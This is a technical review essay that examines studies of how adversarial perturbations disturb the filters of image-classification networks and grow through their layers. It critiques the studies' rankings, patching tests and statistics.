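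At a fixed perturbation strength, an ordinary edge-detection filter fooled a VGG-13 on 27 per cent of images, and a filter trained on 100 images fooled it on 56 per cent. Filters trained against one network also worked on others. A ResNet-50 attacked with a 5 × 5 filter at a weaker setting predicted "window screen" in 39 per cent of successful attacks, which would fit a perturbation that looks like a fine mesh. At the stronger setting, the most common prediction was "swing".

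Warnecke and Rieck say they cannot yet explain how the filters work. They recorded no feature maps, and the perturbations at the stronger setting are large, with a root-mean-square change of about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with a maximum of 8 in most of the experiments on photographs. The filter trained for a VGG-13 also lacks the regular checkerboard because two of its corner weights are close to zero.

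Frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports on networks trained on filtered images to make them favour particular frequencies. One condition kept only the coarsest structure, below 3.5 cycles per image, another used a band of frequencies modelled on human vision, and a third mixed different amounts of blur. None of the networks resisted PGD better than the baseline, possibly because PGD computes a new perturbation against each network. If training shifts a network's reliance to lower frequencies, the attack can shift to them too.

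### The same network with a different ranking

A more basic objection to norm rankings is that different sets of weights can make a ReLU network compute the same function. If we multiply a filter's weights and bias by a positive number c, its output is multiplied by c both before and after the ReLU, because max(0, cz) = c × max(0, z). If we then divide the next layer's weights for that output by c, the next layer computes the same values as before, so the network's output is unchanged for every image, clean or attacked.

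With c = 10, filter V's norm rises from 4 to 40 and the largest change in its map rises from 0.4 to 4. If the toy classifier divides V's peak by 10, the first logit still goes from 1.0 to 1.4. V would now rank far above any filter with a norm of 4, though nothing about the classifier's vulnerability has changed. Sensitivity and change in peak activation grow by the same factor of ten. Relative sensitivity does not, because the clean map grows as well. (In a ResNet, shortcut connections may carry the map to several later layers, so the rescaling has to include everything that adds to the map or reads it.)

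Borkar and colleagues hope that their results will encourage architectures and training methods that produce filters with a small ℓ1 norm, but a small norm helps only if it reduces the effect of the perturbation more than it reduces the effect of the image. For example, halving every weight in a plain ReLU network and shrinking the biases to match would shrink all the logits by the same factor and leave every answer unchanged.

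The norm may still work as a guide because training influences the scale of each filter. Most training methods use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Let a be the ℓ2 norm of a filter's own weights and b the ℓ2 norm of the next layer's weights that multiply its map. Multiplying the filter's weights by c and dividing the next layer's by c changes their share of the penalty to c²a² + b²/c² and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. Setting the bias aside, this share is smallest when the two rescaled norms are equal, ca = b/c. In a network fully trained with weight decay, the maps of large-norm filters should therefore be multiplied by large weights, which gives changes in those maps more influence on the next layer. The product ab avoids the problem of scale altogether, because rescaling leaves it unchanged.

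### What batch normalisation changes

Batch normalisation, a step that many networks apply between the convolution and the ReLU, removes even this link between a kernel's norm and its effect. For each filter, training estimates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the output z. The finished network then computes

y = g × (z − μ)/σ + h,

where training also sets the scale g and the shift h. A change e in the convolution's output becomes a change of g × e/σ, so the limit after normalisation is (|g|/σ) × ‖W‖₁ ‖r‖∞.

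Multiplying the filter's weights by c also multiplies μ and σ by c, so y stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The kernel's norm therefore can't be used by itself to judge the size of the disturbance that reaches the ReLU. Suppose filter A has a norm of 4 and σ = 2, filter B has a norm of 1 and σ = 0.1, and g is 1 for both. Dividing each norm by σ gives 2 for A and 10 for B, so normalisation reverses their ranking.

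Dividing by σ can also raise the sensitivity of filters that ordinary photographs hardly activate. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so the averaging filter's output varies widely while the checkerboard filter's stays close to zero. If their standard deviations are 0.25 and 0.02, and g = 1 for both, normalisation multiplies the averaging filter's output by 4 and the checkerboard filter's by 50. A uniform brightening of 0.03 then shifts the averaging filter's output by 0.12, while checkerboard noise of the same size shifts the checkerboard filter's by 1.5. Training may offset this by making g small for the checkerboard filter. The effect is compatible with earlier studies, cited by Coppola and Lee, in which batch normalisation improved accuracy on clean images but made networks less robust.

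This problem does not affect the first-layer results of Borkar and colleagues, because CaffeNet and the original GoogLeNet have no batch normalisation. The standard designs of ResNet-20 and EfficientNetV2 include it. If Coppola and Lee's versions follow those designs, larger weights cannot make a filter more vulnerable simply by enlarging the noise, because batch normalisation divides the enlargement out. Their correlation would then need another explanation. Perhaps training tends to give larger kernels to the filters the network relies on most. Repeating the comparison with |g| × ‖W‖/σ instead of the kernel norm would help to distinguish the two explanations.

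## Do the most disrupted filters cause the wrong answer?

To find out which filters cause the error, researchers copy feature maps between the clean and attacked runs of the same image. In one test, they run the attacked image, replace some filters' maps with their clean versions, and check whether the right answer returns. In the other, they run the clean image, insert some filters' attacked maps, and check whether the answer becomes wrong.

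Researchers who study language models call such exchanges activation patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the method as replacing one activation at a time in the run on the corrupted input with its value from the clean run, then measuring how much each replacement raises the correct answer's logit relative to the wrong answer's.

### Restoring and inserting

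The two tests can give different results for the same filter. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0 on the clean image, and the attack changes two filters' maps, each of which lowers the lead by 0.6. Together they bring the lead to −0.2, so the network gives the wrong answer. Restoring either clean map corrects the answer, so each filter seems necessary for the error. But inserting either attacked map into the clean run leaves a lead of 0.4, so neither causes an error by itself. If each change lowered the lead by 1.5 instead, inserting either map would make the answer wrong, but restoring only one would not correct it.

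For a whole layer, though, the two tests use the same mixtures of clean and attacked maps. If a layer has 16 filters and no shortcut connection bypasses it, the rest of the network receives only that layer's maps. Restoring the clean maps of filters 1 to 8 in the attacked run then gives the next layer the same input as inserting the attacked maps of filters 9 to 16 into the clean run. Cleaning half of a layer therefore measures how much damage the noise in the other half does on its own.

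### Cleaning half of a layer

Borkar and colleagues ran the restoring test on 1,000 images from the ImageNet training set, one per class, with a universal perturbation added. They ranked the first-layer filters by the ℓ1 norm of their weights and removed the noise from the maps of the top half. The table gives the share of images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Clean images | Attacked images | Attacked, top half cleaned |
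|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Cleaning half of the maps recovered about 95 per cent of the lost accuracy in all three networks. The remaining gap of 0.02 is about 20 images. Using training images probably made little difference, because the clean accuracies are close to those on the 50,000 validation images.

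Borkar and colleagues repeated the test in convolutional layers 2 to 5 of CaffeNet and VGG-16, one layer at a time. In most of these layers, cleaning the top half again recovered most of the lost accuracy. For VGG-16 they report at least 84 per cent of the clean accuracy in one place and about 80 per cent in another. The higher figure corresponds to an accuracy of 0.58, which recovers about three quarters of the loss.

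The noise in the lower-ranked half of the first layer is thus almost harmless on its own. Borkar and colleagues go further and call the top-ranked filters "largely responsible" for the wrong predictions. To support that claim, they would need to compare cleaning the top half with cleaning a random half or the bottom-ranked half, and they report neither comparison. Suppose the correct class leads by 6 and the noise lowers its lead by 10, with every filter contributing equally. Cleaning any half of the filters would cut the reduction to 5 and restore the right answer, so the top half's success would not be evidence that the ranking matters.

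Even a random half of the filters would not be an entirely fair comparison, because filters with large weights tend to carry more noise. Cleaning the top half therefore removes more of the disturbance than cleaning a random half. A stricter test would compare sets of filters that carry equal amounts of noise. It would also need a ranking that stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's answers. The ℓ1 ranking can change under such rescaling.

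The test requires the clean version of each image, which a defender does not have, so it identifies where a repair might work without supplying one. (The defence that Borkar and colleagues built on it uses trained repair units instead.)

### Inserting attacked maps

Coppola and Lee used the inserting test, which they call Adversarial Intervention. They split the network after a chosen layer. The first part turns the clean image into feature maps h, and the second part turns h into the logits z. They also run the attacked image through the first part to get the maps h′. Then they choose a set of filters, Φ, and combine the attacked maps for the filters in Φ with the clean maps for all the others. The second part turns this mixture into new logits, z^Φ.

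They compare the two outputs in two ways:

effect on logits = average of ‖z − z^Φ‖₂

effect on accuracy = 1 − share of images still classified correctly.

Both are averages over images that the network classifies correctly when clean, so accuracy starts at 100 per cent. To score a single filter, Coppola and Lee average the effects of all sets of a given number of filters that include it. For example, a layer of 16 filters has 560 sets of three, and each filter belongs to 105 of them.

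In the toy classifier, inserting V's attacked map raises the first logit from 1.0 to 1.4, above the second logit's 1.2, which flips the answer. If the first logit had started at 0.5, it would have risen only to 0.9, and the answer would have stayed the same. The effect on the logits would still be 0.4, but the effect on accuracy would be zero.

The logit measure therefore registers influences that are too weak to change an answer, as well as changes that could never do so. For example, if an insertion raises all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network by 1, the measured effect is √10, or about 3.2, although the softmax probabilities stay the same. Such a uniform shift does not affect the difference between the correct and the wrong answer's logits, which researchers use in activation patching.

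Coppola and Lee applied the test to the first convolutional layer of their three networks, mostly with Auto-PGD attacks. In the ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, inserting the attacked map of a single filter lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Inserting the maps of three of the 16 filters lowered it by up to 98 points, though most sets of three did little damage. If the effects of single filters added up, three would lower accuracy by at most 57 points. One would expect the larger drop if each map reduces the correct class's lead and the answer changes only when that lead is gone.

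Most sets of seven attacked maps had large effects on the ResNet-20, but some still had almost none. The small digit network was harder to break. Single filters barely mattered, though the worst sets of seven out of 16 lowered accuracy by more than 70 points. In the EfficientNetV2, the worst four of 32 filters lowered it by more than 50 points. Computing time limited the test on this network to sets of at most four filters, since there are already 35,960 sets of four.

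In the ResNet-20, the filters with the largest individual effects were also the most damaging in sets of three. This stable ranking is better evidence that filters differ than the single worst set is, because it averages over many combinations.

### How much the worst three filters show

The 98-point drop is the largest among 560 sets, and a maximum tends to be too high when the same images are used both to find the worst set and to score it. Coppola and Lee do not describe using separate images for scoring, but the resulting error is probably small. If they used 1,000 images, each measured drop would have a standard error of at most 1.6 points, and the largest of 560 such errors would be around 5 points, which is far too small to make a negligible effect look like a near-total failure.

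Their significance tests are less convincing. To compare two filters, they take all sets that contain one but not the other, which gives 91 sets of three on each side, and apply a rank test to the effects. They find that the top filters differ significantly from the bottom ones. But many of the 91 sets share members, so they are not 91 independent observations, and the p-values overstate how certain the differences are.

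A more serious objection is that the mixtures are unnatural. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 16 maps with 16,384 numbers in total. Since the maps all come from the same few pixels, they depend on one another. If one filter had exactly twice the weights of another (and neither had a bias), the values in its map would always be twice those in the other's. Inserting only one of the two attacked maps would break that relation. The later layers would then receive an input that no image can produce, and their response might have little to do with how the attack works.

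*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the networks that score language models' answers, cites a 2025 finding that activation patching can push activations outside their normal range, and that some of the large effects come from circuits the network never uses on ordinary inputs. The library therefore measures how far each inserted activation is from the average clean one, relative to the usual variation. It flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged activation as suspect if inserting it produces at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs.

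Coppola and Lee report no such check. It would need a higher threshold for larger groups of values, because the typical distance of a clean input grows with the square root of the number of values. For the 16 filter outputs at one position, that distance is about 4.

Still, unnaturalness alone can't explain the results, because nearly all 560 sets of three produce mixtures that no image could, and most do little harm. The half-cleaned layers of Borkar and colleagues are mixtures too, and CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 classified them almost as well as clean images. But the most damaging sets may also be those whose maps lie furthest outside the normal range. Inserting maps from a randomly noised image, scaled so that each filter's map changes as much as it does under attack, would help separate the two effects.

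The results cover only the first layer, where every disturbance enters the network. They therefore show which maps let a damaging disturbance through, but not which later filters turn it into a wrong answer. Trying all combinations of filters is practical only in small layers, because a layer of 512 filters has more than 22 million sets of three.

Borkar and colleagues choose filters by the size of their weights, and Coppola and Lee choose them by the damage their attacked maps do. Neither team selects filters by how much their maps changed. A filter's effect in an insertion test depends on the change in its map and on how strongly the later layers react to that change. Because filters with larger kernels also tended to do more damage, the most disrupted and the most damaging filters may largely be the same. An easy, direct test would be to insert the three maps with the highest sensitivity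 and compare the drop in accuracy with the 98-point drop from the three most damaging maps.

### Attacks that stop at the decision boundary

Coppola and Lee repeated the experiment on the ResNet-20 with the Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump attacks. Inserting three maps now had little effect on accuracy, which dropped sharply only when they inserted almost all 16. Yet the filters that moved the logits most were largely the same under all three attacks. They conclude that Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump perturbations spread their effect over more filters than Auto-PGD perturbations do.

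A simpler explanation is that Auto-PGD can push an image far past the decision boundary, while the two other attacks stop close to it. Suppose the correct class leads by 5, and three filters account for 30 per cent of any attack's effect on that lead. If Auto-PGD lowers the lead by 20, these three filters lower it by 6, which is enough to flip the answer. If the Carlini-Wagner attack lowers the lead by only 5.1, the same filters lower it by about 1.5. Flipping the answer then takes 98 per cent of the total effect, and therefore nearly every filter, even though both attacks distribute their effect across the filters in the same way.

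Enlarging the Carlini-Wagner perturbations to the size of the Auto-PGD ones would show which explanation is right. The similar rankings fit the simpler explanation well, since they suggest the attacks differ more in strength than in the filters they act through. But the rankings could also mean that the later layers react strongly to any change in these maps, even from random noise. Coppola and Lee do not report an insertion test with noise.

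### Adding up contributions in the last layer

At the end of many networks, one can calculate each filter's share in the error exactly. This works when the network pools each map of the last convolutional layer into a single number and passes these numbers to one linear layer. Let a be a filter's pooled output on the clean image and a′ its output on the attacked image. Inserting that filter's attacked output raises the wrong class's lead over the right one by

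(a′ − a) × (weight for the wrong class − weight for the right class).

This quantity, summed over all filters, is the attack's total effect on the lead. The logits here are weighted sums, so restoring a filter undoes exactly what inserting it does. In the following invented example, an attack changes the answer from "cat" to "dog".

| Filter | Clean output | Attacked output | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Absolute change | Attacked output × dog weight | Rise in dog's lead |
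|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | **4** | 0 |
| K | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | **3** |
| L | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **4** | 2.5 | 0 |

On the clean image, cat leads by 5.5 to 4.5. Under attack, dog leads by 8.5 to 4.5. The whole shift of 5 in the margin comes from K, which stops supporting cat, and L, which begins to support dog. M changes most, but it raises both logits equally.

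Zhang and colleagues compared sensitivity with contribution to the wrong class in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They used PGD to push images towards each of the ten classes in turn. For every filter that feeds the final linear layer, they multiplied its attacked output by its weight for the target class, as in the second-last column of the table. Then they ranked the filters by this contribution and by sensitivity, and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If d is the difference between a filter's two ranks and n the number of filters, the correlation is

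1 − 6 Σd² / (n³ − n).

The correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten target classes, with a mean of 0.428. For a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, it was above 0.40 for more than half the classes. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that sensitive filters contribute most to the misclassification. However, a correlation of 0.428 is only moderate, because one ranking accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the other.

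It also compares sensitivity with the wrong quantity. The product of attacked output and target weight includes what the filter already contributed on the clean image, so J has the highest contribution in the table even though its output did not change. K, which does the most to cause the error, gets zero because the product leaves out lost support for the right class. Using each filter's exact effect on the lead could therefore make the correlation higher or lower.

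Zhang and colleagues also compared the top of the two rankings. They describe lists of the 20 most sensitive and the 20 most important filters, with each attacked image giving 20 points to its top contributor, 19 to the next, and so on. To compare the lists, they used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other:

similarity = 1 − distance / (length of list 1 + length of list 2).

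The reported similarities on CIFAR-10 range from 0.46 to 0.72, with a mean of 0.554. But two lists of 20 cannot score below 0.5 on this formula. Even if they have no filter in common, 20 substitutions turn one into the other, so the score is at least 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. Either the lists had different lengths or the calculation counted edits differently, for example by treating a substitution as a deletion plus an insertion.

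The choice changes what the result means. With the printed formula and lists of 20, a mean of 0.554 implies about 18 edits, so the lists would be nearly unrelated. If a substitution counts as two edits, the same score means about 11 of the 20 filters appear in both lists in the same order, which would be strong agreement. This version does not fit exactly either, because it would give scores in steps of 0.05 for lists of 20. The rank correlation is the more usable result.

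### Filters and vulnerable regions

Li and colleagues studied the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. PGD with a budget of 8/255 fooled the network on all 8,200 test images it had classified correctly. For one ranking, they multiplied each filter's output by its weight for the original class and by its weight for the class predicted under attack, then ordered the filters by the difference between the two products. They note that one could also insert each filter's attacked value into the clean run and rank the filters by the change in probability, and they treat the two orderings as equivalent.

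However, the orderings can differ if each product uses the weight of its own class, as their description suggests. In the table above, filter J's product is 2 for cat on the clean image and 4 for dog on the attacked image. The gap is 2, even though replacing J's clean output with its attacked output would change nothing. A gap can therefore come from a difference between the classes' weights rather than from the attack.

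Two filters with large gaps nevertheless behave much like K and L. Filter 476 responds to the wheels and tail in clean pictures of planes. When an attack makes the network answer "car", this filter barely responds, and filter 214, which normally responds to the wheels of cars, responds to the plane's wheels instead. The reverse happens when an attack turns a car into a plane. Li and colleagues conclude that the network still detects wheels under attack but attributes them to the wrong vehicle. The reversal makes this explanation more plausible, but they do not report how often restoring these filters' clean outputs brings back the right answer.

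Their other ranking starts from the image. They replace a small square of the clean image with the same square from the attacked one, run the network, and record how far the original class's probability falls and the new class's probability rises. Repeating this across the image gives two maps of its vulnerable regions. For each filter, they enlarge the feature map and mark the region where the filter responds most strongly. The filter's score is the area of overlap between this region and the vulnerable region, divided by the total area they cover together.

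The squares are a real intervention, so they show which parts of the perturbation affect the answer. They test only one part at a time, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this misses combined effects. But the step from regions to filters relies on overlap alone. A filter that responds to a cat's face will score highly whenever the face is vulnerable, even if its weights for the two classes are equal and so it cannot affect the choice between them.

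When the attack makes the classifier label cat images as dogs, filter 403's strongest response moves from the face to the feet, and the overlap measure ranks it among the top 25 filters. The gap measure does not single it out, because the filter's products for the two classes are similar. Li and colleagues regard it as a vulnerable filter that the gap measure misses. But pooling reduces the filter's map to one number and discards the response's position. If the pooled output stays about the same, the shift from face to feet cannot have contributed much to the error through this filter.

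### Turning sensitive filters down

Zhang and colleagues also weakened sensitive filters without exchanging any maps. In the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, they multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10 per cent of filters by a factor β between 0 and 1. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of filters drawn at random from the rest, and averaged the results of three draws. The unaltered network correctly classified 91.1 per cent of clean images and 20.6 per cent of images attacked by PGD with a budget of 2/255.

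At β = 0.95, both altered networks did about equally well on clean images, but the one with weakened sensitive filters did better on attacked images. As β fell further, this advantage disappeared. At about 0.7, the network with weakened sensitive filters could no longer classify even clean images, while the comparison network still worked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensitive filters matter for both accuracy on clean images and resistance to attacks.

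The collapse on clean images can't show that these filters cause adversarial errors, because turning a filter down weakens its normal signal along with the noise. The small gain at β = 0.95 is more relevant, since accuracy on clean images was about equal. But the comparison still favours large effects for the sensitive group, because filters with large outputs tend to be more sensitive, and multiplying them by 0.95 removes more activation than scaling filters from the rest of the network the same way. A closer comparison would weaken filters that are equally active on clean images but change less under attack.

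## How does the disturbance change from the first layer to the last?

A PGD attack with a budget of 2/255 changes each pixel value by less than 1 per cent of its range. Zhang and colleagues found that by the thirteenth convolution of a standard VGG-16, the disturbance is larger than the clean feature maps. Liao and colleagues had described such growth in 2017 and called it the "error amplification effect". The weights of each layer limit how much a disturbance can grow, and the disturbance's direction determines how close it comes to that limit.

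### The largest possible growth

The values entering a layer form one long list, and the size of a disturbance to them is its ℓ2 norm. The layer multiplies the list by its weight matrix W, which lengthens some disturbances and shortens others. The largest factor by which W can lengthen any disturbance is W's largest singular value, written ‖W‖. For example, a layer that triples the first of two numbers and halves the second has singular values of 3 and 0.5. It turns the disturbance (1, 0) into (3, 0), and (0, 1) into (0, 0.5).

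Szegedy and colleagues calculated a convolutional layer's largest singular value from its filters' frequency responses. With a stride of one, the responses at each spatial frequency form a small matrix with a row for each filter and a column for each input map. The layer's largest singular value is the largest singular value of any of these matrices. The disturbance that grows most is therefore a wave of a single frequency, mixed across the input maps in particular proportions.

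ReLU and max pooling cannot lengthen a disturbance, so the limits for K layers multiply:

‖change in output‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖ × ‖perturbation‖.

For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how much each layer can amplify a disturbance: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. The product of these bounds, ignoring the network's normalisation steps, is about 790,000. The researchers warn that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one would rule them out.

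The product of the layers' largest singular values is usually far higher than the actual growth of a disturbance, because the layers rarely stretch the same direction. Suppose the first layer triples the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and triples the second. Both layers have a largest singular value of 3, so the bound is 9. But every disturbance grows by a factor of exactly 1.5, since each number is tripled once and halved once.

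ReLUs can reduce the growth further by blocking part of the disturbance. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, combine the weights and the ReLUs into one matrix:

J = W_L Φ_{L−1} W_{L−1} … Φ₁ W₁.

Each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a one for every ReLU that the image switches on and a zero for every other ReLU. If the perturbation is too small to switch any ReLU, the logits change by exactly J times the perturbation, so the perturbation can grow by at most a factor of J's largest singular value. The product bound has to hold for every possible input, and Roth and colleagues note that it can be arbitrarily loose around real images.

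A lemma in *DeepDefense* (2025) instead multiplies the norms of the masked layers, ΦW. This bound accounts for the blocked ReLUs but still assumes that each layer stretches the disturbance as much as it can, so the exponential growth with depth that *DeepDefense* warns of is a worst case.

### Why an attack grows more than noise

Random noise spreads over all directions, so its length is multiplied by roughly the root mean square of all the singular values. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, and the first few layers together stretch perturbations 30-fold in one direction and halve them in every other. Random noise then shrinks to about 0.74 of its original length, while a perturbation in the stretched direction grows 30-fold.

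An attacker uses the gradient to find the directions that the layers stretch most. Computing the gradient sends a signal backwards through the layers, which stretches the same directions as the forward pass. Roth and colleagues show that repeated forward and backward passes work like the power method, a standard way to find the largest singular value. If a perturbation has equal parts along two directions with gains of 3 and 1, one forward and one backward pass multiply those parts by 9 and 1, so after three rounds their ratio is 729 to 1.

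The correspondence is exact when the attack maximises the size of the change in the logits and the network behaves linearly around the image. Roth and colleagues also report that adversarial perturbations align with the dominant singular vectors in their experiments. An ordinary attack, however, maximises the loss for one class, so it favours directions that change the relevant logits. These need not be the directions that change the logits most overall.

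*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) provides a baseline for unoptimised disturbances. Its theory assumes that a small relative error has the same effect on the logits whichever hidden layer it enters, which holds on average for ReLU networks with suitably scaled random weights. Under this assumption, the total effect of errors that enter at every layer grows with about the square root of the depth. The assumption also implies that extra layers would not amplify a perturbation of the image, because it enters only once.

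### Less pixel noise, same wrong answers

Liao and colleagues noticed the growth because their first defence failed. They trained a denoiser, a network that cleans the image before classification, to match the original's pixels as closely as possible. Against attacks on an Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy on ImageNet images barely changed, from 14.4 per cent without the denoiser to 13.8 per cent with it. A cruder denoiser raised accuracy to 36.7 per cent, even though it left a larger pixel error of 0.0360.

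To explain this, they calculated the relative change in each layer as a whole for 30 attacked images. The disturbance in the first denoiser's images started much smaller than in the undefended images, but it grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was close to the disturbance in the undefended images and far above that in images with Gaussian noise.

They then trained a denoiser to minimise the change in the logits instead of the pixels. It brought the disturbance in the final layer down close to the level of random noise and raised accuracy to 69.2 per cent, although its images differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images did. This is stronger evidence for the role of direction than the growth curves are, because a larger change to the image did less harm. (The attacks were computed against the classifier without the denoiser, so these accuracies do not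 show how the defence would fare against an attacker who knew about it.)

### Layer by layer in VGG-16

Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement filter by filter on CIFAR-10. They used relative sensitivity, which is the size of the change in a map divided by the size of the clean map. The table gives their values for PGD with a budget of 2/255.

| Layer | Standard, after convolution | Standard, after ReLU | Adversarially trained, after convolution | Adversarially trained, after ReLU |
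|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 4.48 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 5.84 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 20.60 | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| 13 | 1.48 | 11.11 | 0.23 | 1.78 |

The ratios measured after the convolutions better show how the disturbance grows with depth. The ratio jumps to 20.60 at layer 12 because the ReLU shrinks the clean maps, not because the disturbance grew, and it falls back to 1.48 after the next convolution.

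In the standard network, the ratio doubles between layers 10 and 13. A plot of all thirteen layers, which averages only the most sensitive filters, also shows it rising layer by layer. Zhang and colleagues write that the ratio rises faster in the standard network than in the adversarially trained one, which is true in absolute terms. In relative terms, it rises faster in the adversarially trained network from layer 10 to layer 12, by about 170 per cent compared with about 50 per cent. At layer 10, the standard network's ratio is already six times that of the adversarially trained network, so much of the difference between the networks must arise earlier.

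The standard network's proportional growth is probably slower because the ratio is near a ceiling. If the values in two maps are unrelated, equally large and scattered around zero in a bell curve, the ratio is √2, or about 1.41. The ratio in layer 13 is 1.48, so the attacked maps there differ from the clean ones about as much as the maps of an unrelated image might. The ratio can't grow much more unless the attacked maps also become larger than the clean ones or tend towards the opposite sign.

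A ceiling would also explain why larger budgets have less and less effect. Raising the budget from 1/255 to 8/255 multiplies the ratio at layer 10 by seven in the adversarially trained network, from 0.06 to 0.42, but only by 2.5 in the standard one, from 0.47 to 1.18. Zhang and colleagues attribute the diminishing effect in the standard network to denoising by its intermediate layers. A ceiling seems a simpler explanation, because the effect diminishes most where the ratio is already high.

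### Gaussian noise peaks early

Under Gaussian noise, relative sensitivity in the standard VGG-16 peaks at the third convolutional layer, drops suddenly and then rises steadily. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the early filters, which detect simple patterns, are sensitive to the high frequencies in the noise. The drop fits the singular-value account, because later filters add up values from many maps and positions, which partly cancels unrelated errors.

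A weak clean response at the third layer would also raise the ratio there, but PGD produces no such peak in the same network. Some later rise is to be expected, because noise that changes the network's prediction must also change its last layers. Accuracy falls from 91.1 per cent on clean images to 82.7 per cent under the mildest noise and 39.9 per cent under the strongest, which is still about twice the accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255.

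The disturbance may not always peak early. In the ResNet-110 that Rothauge and colleagues studied, uniform noise and FGSM perturbations both grew through most of the network.

### What shortcut connections change

A residual block adds its input x to the output of its convolutions, F(x). A small disturbance δ therefore leaves the block as δ + J_F δ, where J_F is the matrix that describes how the convolutions respond to small changes. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a paper about language models, gives the squared length of the result, and the same algebra applies to a ResNet:

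‖δ + J_F δ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖J_F δ‖² + 2 δᵀJ_F δ.

Suppose δ has length 1 when it enters a residual block, and the block's convolutions respond by adding a change of length 0.5. The disturbance leaves with length 1.5 if the two point the same way, 1.12 if they are at right angles, and 0.5 if they are opposed. If the convolutions don't respond to δ at all, it still leaves with length 1. A layer in a plain network can remove a disturbance by not responding to it, but a residual block has to produce an opposing change.

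*Exploding and vanishing gradients in deep neural networks* (2026) proves that, in idealised networks with randomly drawn layers, shortcuts bring the long-run growth rates closer to those of a network that passes its input on unchanged. Shortcuts should therefore make disturbances less likely to die out or explode. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* also predicts that amplification levels off with depth if each block's convolutional output is divided by the square root of the depth.

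Shortcuts do not necessarily lower the worst case. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) derives a bound that contains a factor of 1 + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ for each block of two convolutions, and describes its growth as more modest than that of VGG's product. But for the same weights without shortcuts, the factor is ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖, which is always smaller. If every norm is 2, the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 give a bound of 5⁸, about 391,000, compared with 4⁸, about 66,000, without the shortcuts. The residual bound can be lower only if training gives residual networks smaller weights.

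### Measurements from 2025

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to count the active features at several depths of a ResNet-18. PGD images activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as clean images in the first three of the network's four stages, and 2.8 times as many in the last. FGSM images activated about 1.3 times as many until the last stage, where the ratio fell to 1.02. The FGSM disturbance may have persisted in that stage, because activating different features in equal number would also give a ratio near 1.

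*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) measures direction rather than size, comparing an image's features at each layer of a ResNet-20 with the average features of its correct class. Clean images move closer to their class average from layer to layer, while attacked images deviate from this path. A single threshold on the similarity detected 80 per cent of the attacked images.

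In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the disturbance grows gradually or suddenly. They defined d(k) as the squared ℓ2 change at stage k of a network divided by the number of values, and calculated the growth factor d(k+1)/d(k), with a small constant added to the denominator. They did this for harmless changes (crops, flips and random noise) and for the attacks FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack (an ensemble that includes Auto-PGD). For each step between stages, they set a limit at the mean growth factor of the harmless changes plus three standard deviations.

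At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.5 per cent of attacked images but only 3.6 per cent of harmlessly changed ones. The table lists results for each network, and the last column shows which step most often had the largest growth factor.

| Images | Networks | Attacked images over a limit | Largest factor's share of the sum of all factors | Usual place of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
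| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 98%, 90% | 90%, 76% | Final features to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 96%, 97% | 67%, 63% | Final features to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 83%, 84% | 60%, 51% | Into the last residual stage |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 82%, 84% | 80%, 78% | Into the last convolutional stage |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 85%, 86% | 76%, 71% | Into the last residual stage |
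| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 84%, 82% | 53%, 78% | Image to first stage |

Yun and colleagues conclude that the disturbance from an attack tends to grow in a few large jumps rather than steadily. Their method exaggerates each large jump's share of the growth because it adds the growth factors, which combine by multiplication. For example, factors of 10, 2, 2 and 2 enlarge the squared change 80-fold. The factor of 10 makes up 62.5 per cent of their sum, but only about 53 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

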